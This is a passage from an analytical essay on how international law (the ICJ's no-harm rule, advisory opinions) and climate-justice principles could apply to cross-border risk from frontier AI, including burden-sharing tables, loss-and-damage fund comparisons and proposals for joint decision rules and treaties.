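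The claim that the precautionary principle applies to AI is weaker. Some of the authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite disagree with them. One legal scholar confines the principle to the environment. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law, and the tribunal in 2011 saw only a trend toward that status. The principle has gained acceptance since then, but mostly in environmental cases.

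The requirements of the precautionary principle are also unclear. A strict version would make developers prove that a model was safe before training it, and few frontier models would pass. But Druzin and colleagues concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support, and the ICJ declined to adopt it in Pulp Mills. A milder version requires only cost-effective measures, and a government could claim that a few mandatory tests were enough. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strict precaution can forbid regulation as well as inaction. For example, delaying AI might also delay new medicines that would have saved lives.

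The right to life is hard to invoke across borders because human rights treaties mainly protect people on a state's own territory or under its control. A woman in Nairobi is neither on American territory nor under American control. China has also never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main worldwide treaty that contains this right, though it has signed it. But the right may not need to cover foreigners to help them. If the United States owes its own residents protection from extinction, the measures it took to protect them would also protect people in Nairobi.

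The no-harm rule is a firmer basis for much the same conclusion. States broadly accept it, and it requires them to act before anyone is hurt. The Commission's definition of harm covers people and property as well as the environment.

### What the Court said about climate change

The ICJ gave its most detailed account of these duties on 23 July 2025, in answer to questions from the General Assembly about climate change. The judges were unanimous, which had happened in only four earlier advisory opinions, according to the American Society of International Law. The full text is in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

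The Court held that due diligence requires laws, monitoring and enforcement that cover private companies, and that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge a risk. The more likely and serious the harm, the more a state must do, and for climate change the Court called the standard "stringent". It said a government may commit a wrongful act by licensing fossil fuel exploration or by failing to regulate companies' emissions. The wrong is the government's own failure to take care, so nobody has to show that it controlled the company. The same reasoning would apply to a government that licensed or ignored a reckless AI training run.

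The Court rejected some states' argument that the no-harm rule covers only direct damage from one country to another, like the fumes from Trail. It relied on its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which it had said that states must respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control.

The Court also found that these climate duties are obligations *erga omnes*, meaning that states owe them to all other states. Any state can therefore demand that a violation stop, even if it has suffered no special damage, but only an injured state can claim compensation for itself. If this carried over to AI, Bolivia could demand that a violation stop without showing that it was in more danger than other countries.

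It would be much clearer which government had failed to act on AI risk than on climate change, because frontier AI comes from a few companies in two countries. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so the Court had to explain how to divide responsibility among them.

The risk from AI is harder to establish in court than the risk from climate change. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and described the risk to the climate as "indisputably established". Experts on AI still disagree about whether the risk is large or negligible. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its reports would take years to gain similar authority. A court could still require states to take basic care despite the uncertainty, but it would be less likely to hold them to a stringent standard.

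The Court also based the duty to all states on their common interest in shared parts of the environment, such as the atmosphere and the high seas. An AI model is not a shared resource, so judges would have to extend this reasoning to cover AI risk. Human survival is at least as much a common interest as clean air, but a cautious court might still refuse.

### The argument that AI risk is lawful

A developer country would probably argue that training a model is a lawful activity on its own territory and causes no physical harm elsewhere. The International Law Commission limited its articles on transboundary harm to harm that results from an activity's "physical consequences", to exclude the effects of monetary, social and economic policy. Call-centre workers in Manila who lost their jobs to an American model would have no claim under these articles.

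The Commission's example of a weapons store shows how the limit might apply to catastrophes. Storing weapons counts as dangerous if the explosives could blow up by accident, but not merely because someone might later start a war with them. Loss of control is more like the explosion, since the danger comes from the system itself. With misuse, another person's decision comes between the training and the harm, which makes it more like the war. An outside country would therefore have a better claim about an AI that might escape than about one that terrorists might use to design a pathogen. Even then, a developer country could argue that software has no physical quality, and no court has settled the point. The reply is that an AI that shut down hospitals or released a pathogen would have physical consequences.

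The nuclear weapons opinion supports the view that states are free to take even enormous risks. In 1996 the Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in self-defence when its survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this finding, which passed on the president's casting vote. Since the law does not clearly prohibit every use of nuclear weapons, it seems unlikely to stop a state from training an AI model.

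A country has a stronger case in asking for more care with frontier AI than in asking a court to ban it, because the no-harm rule was written for lawful activities. States may build nuclear reactors, for instance, but a state that never inspected them would violate the rule. A government also could not claim self-defence merely because it fears that falling behind a rival in AI threatens its survival, since that fear is not an armed attack.

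### A claim by an outside country

Suppose Kenya wants the International Court of Justice to order the United States to regulate an AI training run. The Court can hear a case only if both states have consented, either in general or for that dispute. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China has not given general consent. A treaty that sends disputes to the Court would also give it jurisdiction, but neither country seems to be bound by such a treaty on frontier AI.

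The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, met this obstacle in 2014. It brought claims against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, and the other six, including the United States and China, refused to take part.

In 2016 the Court dismissed the three remaining cases without considering whether the states had broken the law. It held that the Marshall Islands had no legal dispute with the three governments when it filed its claims, because they could not have known that it opposed their conduct. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it. Kenya could easily avoid this problem by sending Washington a formal protest and waiting for an answer.

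Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, still accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, with exceptions, so it would be easier to sue than the United States. But in 2017 it excluded most claims about nuclear disarmament and began requiring six months' notice of any new case. It could use those six months to exclude claims about AI too.

If Kenya did get a hearing, it would have to prove a risk before any harm had occurred, and most of the evidence would be inside the company. The Corfu Channel judgment offers some help, because the Court accepted indirect evidence from Britain, which could not inspect Albania's records. Kenya could use the developers' own warnings and published test results as indirect evidence.

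Kenya's best claim would probably be that the United States had made no proper assessment and had notified nobody. The judges could accept this claim by finding that the risk was serious enough to require an assessment, without choosing between LeCun's estimate and Irving's. Argentina similarly won on procedure when it could not prove unlawful pollution.

According to the United Nations text of the climate opinion, a state can be responsible for a wrongful act whether or not the act causes damage. Kenya would have to prove causation, by showing a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus", only if it wanted compensation. It could do so after a limited disaster if the developer's logs survived. After an extinction there would be nobody to compensate, so the useful remedies are orders to stop the violation and to prevent another.

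The Court can also issue a temporary order within weeks if irreparable harm is imminent. In 1973 it told France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped radioactive fallout on Australia and New Zealand. France refused to appear and went on testing. In 1974, however, it announced it would move its tests underground, and the Court closed the cases. A final judgment against the United States or China would be no easier to enforce than a temporary order, because enforcement is up to the UN Security Council, where both have a veto.

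### Asking the Court for an advisory opinion

The General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on any legal question, without the consent of the states concerned. No country has a veto in the Assembly, and the United States and China hold two of its 193 votes. In 1994 it requested the nuclear weapons opinion by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. The 78 votes were 64% of those cast, so the request did not need a two-thirds majority.

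Small countries can start the process of requesting an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. The climate request grew out of a campaign by law students at the University of the South Pacific and had the support of more than 130 states, according to Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) reports that a record number of states and organisations took part. The opinion came 28 months after the request, which is a long time in AI development. The Court can work faster. Its opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank took seven months in 2003 and 2004.

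The wording of any request to the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI would matter a great deal. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and the judges split on the hardest part of the answer. In 2023 it asked what states must do to protect the climate and what follows if they fail, and it received a unanimous, detailed answer. Countries exposed to another state's AI risk would therefore do better to ask what care a state must take over frontier AI than whether anyone may build it. The request should also come from the General Assembly. In 1996 the Court turned down a similar question about nuclear weapons from the World Health Organization because it fell outside that organization's work.

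An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice would not be binding, though Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes the court's climate opinion as authoritative guidance. An opinion on AI could specify what an adequate assessment of a training run must contain and when governments must warn others, which would make a later breach easier to prove. But the court's nuclear opinion is a discouraging precedent. In 1996 the judges unanimously found that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations. The Marshall Islands relied on that finding 18 years later because states still had not done so.

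The Court might also say that the no-harm rule does not cover AI, which would leave outside countries worse off than they are now, when they can at least argue that it does. On balance the request still seems worthwhile, because the Court has twice read the rule broadly and the alternative is a lawsuit that neither developer country has to answer.

A favourable opinion could also be useful outside court. International law lets an injured state respond to a violation with *countermeasures*, which are otherwise unlawful acts such as suspending a trade commitment. Countermeasures must be proportionate, and the law is unsettled on whether an uninjured state may use them. If a developer country ignored its duty of care, an outside country with a large market could cite the opinion to justify restricting AI products from the developer country.

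## Climate justice as a model for AI risk between countries

An international court could tell the United States or China to take more care with frontier AI, but it would probably not settle who should pay for the extra safety or what exposed countries should get in return. Governments have argued about the same questions in climate negotiations since the early 1990s. The principles debated there can be tried out on AI, and the negotiations show how much such principles influence powerful countries.

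### The main principles

According to *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, climate ethicists largely agree on three principles. One is the *polluter-pays principle*, under which those who caused the problem pay in proportion to their contribution. The money compensates the victims, and the prospect of paying discourages further pollution. The principle works less well for old emissions, because many of the people responsible are dead and few of them knew that burning coal would warm the planet.

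Under the *beneficiary-pays principle*, those who gained from the pollution pay, whether or not they caused it. A Briton born in 2000 had no part in burning coal in the Victorian era but inherited roads and universities that it helped to pay for. Under the *ability-to-pay principle*, the wealthy pay in proportion to their wealth. This principle is the easiest to apply because nobody has to trace causes, but a rich country that kept its emissions low owes as much as an equally rich one that did not.

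Another approach treats the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide as a common resource in which everyone has an equal share. A country that has used more than its population's share then owes something to those that have used less.

The 1992 UN climate treaty drew on several of these ideas when it gave countries "common but differentiated responsibilities". All countries must act, but those that contributed more to climate change or have more resources must do more. The treaty listed the developed countries that had extra duties.

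Mintz-Woo discusses a newer principle, "polluter pays, then receives". Under it, emitters would compensate those who lose from warming and then collect from those who gain from it, such as farmers in cold countries. Collecting from those who gain matters little for the climate, where losers far outnumber winners, but it matters more for AI, which could bring large gains to countries that did nothing to produce them.

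### Who emitted and who suffers

The United States has emitted 542 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1850, more than a fifth of the world total, according to *World's biggest historic polluter* (Evans, 2026). China comes second with 336 billion and Russia third with 185 billion. The American total exceeds the combined total of the 133 lowest-emitting countries, where more than 3 billion people live. Relative to current population, the United States has emitted about 7 times as much as China and 25 times as much as India.

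The IPCC estimates that 3.3 to 3.6 billion people live in places highly vulnerable to climate change. Between 2010 and 2020, floods, droughts and storms killed people there at 15 times the rate in the least vulnerable regions. The least developed countries emit 1.7 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person each year and small island states emit 4.6 tonnes, compared with a world average of 6.9 tonnes.

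Countries do not divide neatly into rich polluters and poor victims. The Center for Global Development calculates that low-income countries account for only 2% to 3% of greenhouse gas emissions since 1850, but that nine large developing countries, including China, India and Brazil, account for 30%. India is both a large emitter and vulnerable to climate change.

The largest emitter also harms itself. Stanford University (2026) summarises a study in *Nature* which found that American emissions since 1990 have caused more than $10 trillion of damage worldwide, including $500 billion in India, $330 billion in Brazil and nearly $3 trillion in the United States itself. With an equity weight of 10, India's loss would exceed the American loss. China's emissions caused $8.7 trillion of damage, according to Down To Earth's *US emissions caused over $10tn in global economic damage since 1990*. Nature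 Asia (2026) reports the researchers' caution that emitters do not necessarily owe these sums, because compensation is a moral and legal question.

### The principles applied to AI

As with climate change, a few countries cause AI risk, many people are exposed to it, and the gains are unequal. The risk from AI comes from even fewer countries. The United States has produced about a fifth of all carbon dioxide emissions, but it hosts about 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022.

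In one respect the polluter-pays principle fits AI better than it fits carbon. The people responsible are alive, many of them have warned of the danger, and they can still change course, so the usual excuses for old emissions don't apply. But AI has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which does the same harm whoever emits it. A company could train twenty harmless models and then a dangerous one. Two companies could use the same computing power and create very different risks because one tests its models more carefully.

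The harm may also never happen, but a developer country could still owe something for exposing others to the risk, just as the law punishes drunk drivers for endangering others even when they get home safely. In the earlier illustration, countries other than the developer would lose about $7,400 trillion in a catastrophe. A training run with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing one would then cost them $740 billion in expected losses, and a run with a 1-in-a-million chance about $7 billion. Because experts disagree widely about the probability, no developer is likely to agree to pay.

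Under the beneficiary-pays principle, outside countries would pay part of the bill because they gain from AI too. It seems fair to charge Taiwanese chip exporters and the Gulf funds that own shares in AI companies, but much less fair to charge a Nigerian student for using a free chatbot when she had no say in whether anyone built it. One solution is to charge only countries whose gains exceed their expected losses.

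"Polluter pays, then receives" would make this adjustment automatically. In the earlier illustration, at a 2% risk, the developer country would owe the others their expected net loss of about $109 trillion. Below a risk of about 0.5%, the rest of the world would owe the developer country. Companies already collect some of what the rest of the world would owe through their prices, so a fair account would subtract that amount.

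Under the ability-to-pay principle, Japan and Norway would pay for a danger they can't control, while the countries developing AI would pay less. The principle is better suited to helping victims of a cyberattack that nobody can trace.

Equal shares require something to divide, and the nearest equivalent for AI is a limit on total risk. Suppose governments agreed that the world should never accept more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and divided this by population. The United States would get 0.04 percentage points and India 0.18. A US company that wanted to run a 0.1% risk would have to buy the other 0.06 points from countries like India, which would be paid before any catastrophe happened. But nobody could check whether the company was running a 0.1% risk or a 2% risk, and a government might sell its share at the expense of its people's safety and keep the money.

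Under the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, every state would have some duties, such as reporting AI incidents and controlling the sale of dangerous DNA, and countries that develop AI would have heavier ones. The climate treaty shows the risk of listing those countries by name. Its 1992 list of developed countries left out China, and Carbon Brief's *China's emissions have now caused more global warming than EU* shows how outdated the list has become. A draft text on climate finance from November 2024 would still have divided the costs among developed countries alone, according to their cumulative emissions. A list of AI developer countries would go out of date faster, for example if France's Mistral reached the frontier. A better rule would give the heavier duties to any state that hosts a training run above a certain size.

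The table shows how each principle would divide the cost of making AI safer. The shares are rough because computing capacity measures activity rather than danger. The last row weights income and responsibility equally, as small island states once proposed for climate change.

| Principle | Measure used | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluter pays | AI computing capacity added since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
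| Beneficiary pays | Estimated gains from AI | 20–50% | 10–20% | 35–65% |
| Ability to pay | GDP | 25% | 17% | 58% |
| Equal shares | Computing capacity above a country's share of population | Nearly all | None | Very little |
| Differentiated responsibilities | Half GDP, half computing capacity | 49% | 13% | 38% |

The United States would prefer to pay according to GDP, and China according to equal shares, since China's share of the world's people is larger than its share of computing capacity. Climate negotiators also choose principles that favor their own countries. *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* quotes India's climate plan, which defends its people's "right to grow", and notes that President Trump also appealed to fairness when he announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement.

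No fund can compensate anyone after extinction, so the principles can only guide how countries divide the cost of preventing it. A rich country can build sea walls while a poor one floods, but its wealth can't protect it from extinction. An American government that believed in the danger should therefore be more careful about AI than about carbon. American carbon policy shows that a country's self-interest can give others little protection.

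### American carbon costs, global and domestic

US agencies used the social cost of carbon to judge how strict their climate rules should be. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) describes how the figure changed with each president. In 2010 the Obama administration published values that counted damage worldwide. In 2017 President Trump withdrew them, and the Environmental Protection Agency began to count only damage inside the United States.

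Congress's audit office, the GAO, compared the two sets of values in the same dollars and at the same 3% discount rate, which is the yearly reduction applied to future damage. The cost fell from $50 to $7 for a tonne emitted in 2020, and from $82 to $11 for a tonne emitted in 2050. These values imply that the United States bears about 14% of the damage from its own emissions, which is its loss share for carbon. The *Nature* study implies nearly 30% for past damage, so even this share is uncertain.

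The administration also calculated the cost at a discount rate of 7%. In a 2019 rule on power plants, this reduced the figure from $8 to $1, so giving less weight to the future had about as large an effect as leaving out harm to other countries. The lower values helped to justify weaker rules, including the replacement of the Clean Power Plan, which had limited emissions from power stations, and looser standards for methane leaks and fuel efficiency (S&P Global, 2020).

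In 2021, President Biden restored estimates of the social cost of carbon that count damage worldwide, and by 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 at $140 to $380. Trump has since ended the government's use of the measure, which his administration calls too uncertain and logically flawed (Center on Global Energy Policy, *The social cost of carbon is gone*). In February 2026, the EPA also revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, the basis of federal climate regulation (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump repeals EPA's ability to regulate climate pollution*). Environmental groups promised to challenge the repeal in court.

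The theory predicts the 2017 change for a selfish country, since $7 is the global cost multiplied by the American share of the losses. The later decisions go further, because even a government that cared only about Americans would want some limit on emissions that have cost them nearly $3 trillion, unless it rejected that estimate or thought regulation would cost more. So outside countries can't count on a developer government to protect them even as much as its own people's interests require.

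One argument for global values appeals to self-interest. Kingdon and Rennert object that domestic values ignore reciprocity, the possibility that other countries may cut their emissions if the United States does. At a domestic value of $7 a tonne, other countries would have to cut about six tonnes for each American tonne for the full $50 to be in Americans' own interest. The United States emits only about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, so other countries would have to cut their emissions by almost the same proportion as it did. Reciprocity on AI is simpler to arrange because it needs only one other country. If China matched each American dollar of safety spending, and its spending was equally effective, a United States that bore 25% of the losses would leave twice as much risk as a global planner would, compared with four times as much without matching.

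### The small island states and the loss-and-damage fund

In 1991, Vanuatu, on behalf of an alliance that small island states had formed in 1990, proposed an insurance pool for countries that would lose land to rising seas. Industrial countries would pay into the pool, with half of the contributions based on their income and half on their emissions. The formula came from a 1963 treaty on liability for nuclear accidents. The governments negotiating the climate treaty left the pool out of it.

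The islands could not threaten anyone with sanctions, so they negotiated as a bloc and allied with larger developing countries. They also relied on science. The Mongabay commentary *From victims to claimants* (2022) argues that the IPCC's findings support treating island peoples as claimants with a right to reparations instead of victims in need of aid. Islands later led the effort to obtain the International Court of Justice's climate opinion.

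Rich countries gave way slowly. In 2013 governments created a body to study "loss and damage", the harm that remains after countries have adapted as well as they can, but did not set up a fund. When they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they stated that its article on loss and damage provided no basis for liability or compensation. They agreed to a fund only in November 2022, 31 years after the campaign began and a few months after floods in Pakistan killed about 1,700 people. Pakistan emits less than 1% of the world's greenhouse gases, according to the Prindle Institute (2022), and it chaired the main group of developing countries that year.

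Countries had pledged $768 million to the loss and damage fund and paid in $321 million by April 2025, according to Ekonomim's *İklim Kayıp ve Zarar Fonu'ndan 250 milyon dolarlık ilk destek*. Pledges have since risen only to $822 million, and the fund had paid out nothing by November 2026, according to AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026). The pledges amount to less than 0.01% of the damage that the *Nature* study attributes to American emissions alone. The United States has left the fund, according to e-mc2.gr's *US has caused $10tn worth of climate damage since 1990, research finds*. In late 2025 it was still unclear whether China would contribute, according to Radio Universidad de Chile's *COP30* (2025).

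In the first call for proposals from the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, 119 countries submitted 176 requests worth $2.8 billion. The board raised the amount it had set aside from $250 million to $342 million, with at least half for small islands and the least developed countries, the fund reports (FRLD, 2026). The board also postponed its first awards until December 2026.

The fund acted more quickly for Nepal, where floods in August 2026 killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. In October the board earmarked $20 million, less than 0.5% of the estimated cost of rebuilding, according to *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* in The New Indian Express. Nepal must still submit a proposal, and the European Union's representative insisted that the decision set no precedent.

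The islands won a fund that gives grants instead of loans and has a board on which developing countries hold a majority. But rich countries never accepted a duty to pay, so they decide how much money the fund gets. Outside countries negotiating over AI would do better to secure binding payments first and then argue about who runs the fund. They also can't wait 31 years as the islands did, which is far longer than frontier AI has existed.

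### A workable counterpart for AI

A levy on frontier training would raise money without a new round of pledges each year. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, has proposed similar levies on flights, shipping and fossil fuel production to pay for climate damage, according to Ekonomim. A levy equal to 1% of private investment in AI companies in 2025 would raise about $3.4 billion a year, four times the total pledged to the loss-and-damage fund.

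The levy should depend on safety as well as computing power. If the rate fell when a model passed independent safety tests, careful developers would pay less and every developer would have a reason to test. The levy's weakness is that only the government of the country where a model is trained can easily collect it. Congress would have to tax American companies partly for foreigners' benefit, and the companies would warn that the money was helping China catch up.

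Outside countries could spend the proceeds on resilience before anything went wrong, for example on laboratories that detect new pathogens, vaccine factories, and backup systems for hospitals and power grids. These would save lives in a pandemic or a cyberattack but do little against a permanent loss of control over AI, so a fund can't replace safety work by developers.

An AI fund would have to pay quickly. One of the loss-and-damage fund's co-chairs told AFP that it is "not an emergency response fund", and countries normally wait months for a decision. ECO's *Sem o maior financiador, maior fundo climático veio à COP "mostrar resultados"* (2026) reports that the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, has disbursed $7.4 billion of the $22 billion it has committed and has lost its largest contributor, the United States. Automatic payments can also be slow if their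 conditions are too strict. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, sold in 2017, released money for COVID-19 only after more than 100,000 people had died. An AI fund should therefore hold cash in advance and spend most of it on preparation.

Developers could give outside countries more of the gains by promising them cheap use of advanced models and of any medicines the models help discover. This would make the risk less unfair and reduce how much of it a selfish developer country would accept. Blomquist and colleagues warn that restrictions on exporting AI technology could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots". But wide access to the most capable models could help someone design a pathogen, so it is safer to share finished medicines and closely monitored services. The American directive of June 2026 easily cut off foreign users, so the promise would need to be a binding contract.

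### Ozone and arms control as alternatives

A sceptic could say that climate politics has been a slow failure and should not be copied. Humanity has already emitted more than 95% of the carbon dioxide it can emit without exceeding 1.5°C of warming, according to Evans. The UN climate conference in Turkey ended on 22 November 2026 without agreement on its general text (Libnanews' *After COP31, how to finance Lebanon's adaptation?*). Its finance decisions set out a two-year programme of workshops and reports but included no new money (Libnanews' *COP31*).

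The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did far better. Governments agreed to it two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Every UN member has joined, and production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%. Like frontier AI, these chemicals came from a small number of companies. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

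The ozone treaty used principles of justice, so it doesn't show that they are useless. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from the early 1990s a fund paid for by richer countries covered their additional costs. This was common but differentiated responsibility, and the sums were small enough that donors paid.

Self-interest also helped the ozone treaty. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would bring Americans about $3.6 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. Manufacturers expected to sell substitutes for the banned chemicals. AI companies are being asked to limit their most valuable product, and they have no equally capable substitute that is known to be safe. The ozone treaty is therefore a good model for the form of an AI agreement, but a poor guide to how willingly developers would accept one.

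Arms control fits the rivalry between the United States and China better than either environmental treaty does. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits and inspections because each feared for its own survival, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. But these agreements protected other countries only as a side effect and gave them no say. They also depended on relations between the two powers, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. An AI treaty modelled on them could reduce the danger without giving Kenya a share of the gains or money for its hospitals.

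The IPCC finds that climate policy has prevented several billion tonnes of emissions a year, and the cost of solar power fell by 85% between 2010 and 2019. Much of this progress came from making clean energy cheap, which required no agreement about who was to blame. Research that made AI safety cheaper could similarly lead developers to do more of it, even if no one has settled what they owe to others.

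## Ways to count every country's risk preferences in a joint decision

Compensation can make AI risk fairer, but it doesn't determine how much risk the world should take. Countries with different cutoffs can't each choose their own level of risk, so to decide together they need a rule for combining their cutoffs into one.

### Who takes part now

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold more talks. The White House named them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

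The two presidents also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked whether the text defines an incident and who sits at each end of the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The channel does not seem to have opened yet.

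Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. They agreed that a human must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also supported minimal safeguards but said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The two countries have so far announced no limits on what a company may train.

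At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, pledged to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and to stop work on a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company sets its own level, with advice from "trusted actors" such as its home government, so a developer in California doesn't have to consult anyone in Kenya. Most major AI companies have also accepted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though Chatham House, a British think tank, describes the code as non-binding and highly contested.

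The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The members serve as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. The panel can assess evidence but cannot make rules. In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that nobody can be sure of preventing AI from causing harm, and that many countries lack the capacity to evaluate the most advanced models themselves. A full report is due in 2027.

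A week later, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where every government had an equal seat. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs are expected to look for common understandings on priority areas, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The United States and China attended the Geneva session but showed little interest in collective commitments, Komaitis (2026) writes in *The Internet Had a North Star*. Outside countries therefore have an equal place only in a forum that has no power to impose restrictions.

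### Three blocs with different cutoffs

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the world consists of three blocs.

| Bloc | Share of people | Share of income | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 20% | 60% | 3% |
| Middle-income | 60% | 30% | 1% |
| Low-income | 20% | 10% | 0.2% |

A weighted mean multiplies each bloc's cutoff by its weight and adds up the results. Weighting by income gives 0.6 × 3% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.2%, or about 2.1%, and weighting by population gives about 1.2%. The population median is the cutoff of the middle person when everyone in the world is ranked from most to least cautious. That person lives in the middle-income bloc, so the median is 1%.

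The last column of the next table swaps the cutoffs of the developers and the low-income bloc, making the rich countries the cautious ones.

| Rule | Joint cutoff | Joint cutoff after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Developers decide alone | 3% | 0.2% |
| Mean weighted by income | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Mean weighted by population | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Population median | 1% | 1% |
| Everyone must agree to go ahead | 0.2% | 0.2% |
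| Everyone must agree to stop | 3% | 3% |

The choice of rule changes the answer by a factor of 15, more than most of the economic assumptions do. Weighting by income favors the rich as much as adding up unweighted dollars does. The population mean allows a 1.2% risk, which 80% of people in the example would refuse, because the developers' high cutoff raises the average. The median doesn't depend on how far the developers' cutoff is above 1%.

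When the low-income bloc is the more cautious one, a veto protects the poorest people from a risk they don't want. If the preferences are swapped, the rich bloc in effect holds the veto and can deny the low-income bloc medicines and growth for which its people would accept a 3% risk. This second case is possible, since people in poor countries may accept more risk than Europeans. A rule that protects cautious countries therefore doesn't necessarily favour poor ones. Anyone who wants to help the poor should give them votes and a share of the gains, whichever way they would vote.

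### What happens when countries disagree

Unanimity gives the lowest cutoff in the table or the highest, depending on what happens when the blocs don't agree. If AI companies needed everyone's permission to go ahead, the most cautious bloc would decide. Today they need nobody's permission, so a body that requires unanimity can restrict them only if the least cautious bloc agrees.

UN negotiations usually work in this second way. Chatham House warns that consensus could weaken any text on AI to the minimum that every country will accept. The Center on International Cooperation argues that the Global Dialogue's inclusiveness makes it legitimate but also makes agreement harder. The members of the 1992 climate treaty never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, which lets a few determined countries block almost anything.

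Payments could persuade countries not to veto going ahead. The highest risk a bloc would accept rises roughly in proportion to its gain, so the low-income bloc would accept a 1% risk instead of 0.2% if payments raised its gain about fivefold. But if 190 countries each had a veto, any of them could hold out for a larger payment than it needs.

### Proposals for a joint body

The most detailed draft treaty would give the decision to the two developer countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes stopping work towards superintelligence until it can be done safely, which might take decades. MIRI is an American group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴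 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval.

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the treaty. The council could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues argue that the council should be small because the treaty must change quickly as the technology does, and each extra member makes that harder.

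This arrangement would empower Washington and Beijing, though it could still serve cautious people elsewhere well. A halt would spare Kenyans the risk even if Kenya had no vote. But Kenya would depend on those two governments continuing to want a halt, since they could raise the limits. Outside countries would also have to obey rules they had not made. For example, a Brazilian university could not keep more than 16 top-end AI chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

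Outside countries have some bargaining power because the treaty would not work without them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. Countries asked to join could demand council seats in return, although Scher and colleagues expect sanctions would persuade some reluctant states.

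*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, gives more weight to who decides. It makes legitimate decision-making one of three aims for a proposed treaty, alongside sharing AI's benefits and reducing its risks. Countries would first agree on these aims, then add protocols on specific problems. A safety protocol would leave low-risk AI alone, license riskier systems, confine very risky ones to a joint international laboratory and ban the most dangerous until they could be made safe.

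A council would take the main political decisions, with a scientific commission to advise it and an agency to monitor compliance. Kenya's or Bolivia's power would depend on the council's membership and voting rule. A core group of countries could adopt the safety protocol first, with everyone else joining later. This would be faster than waiting for 193 governments, but the core group would write the rules. Outside countries would benefit from having the voting rule written into the original convention, because it is hard to agree on one afterwards, as the climate treaty shows.

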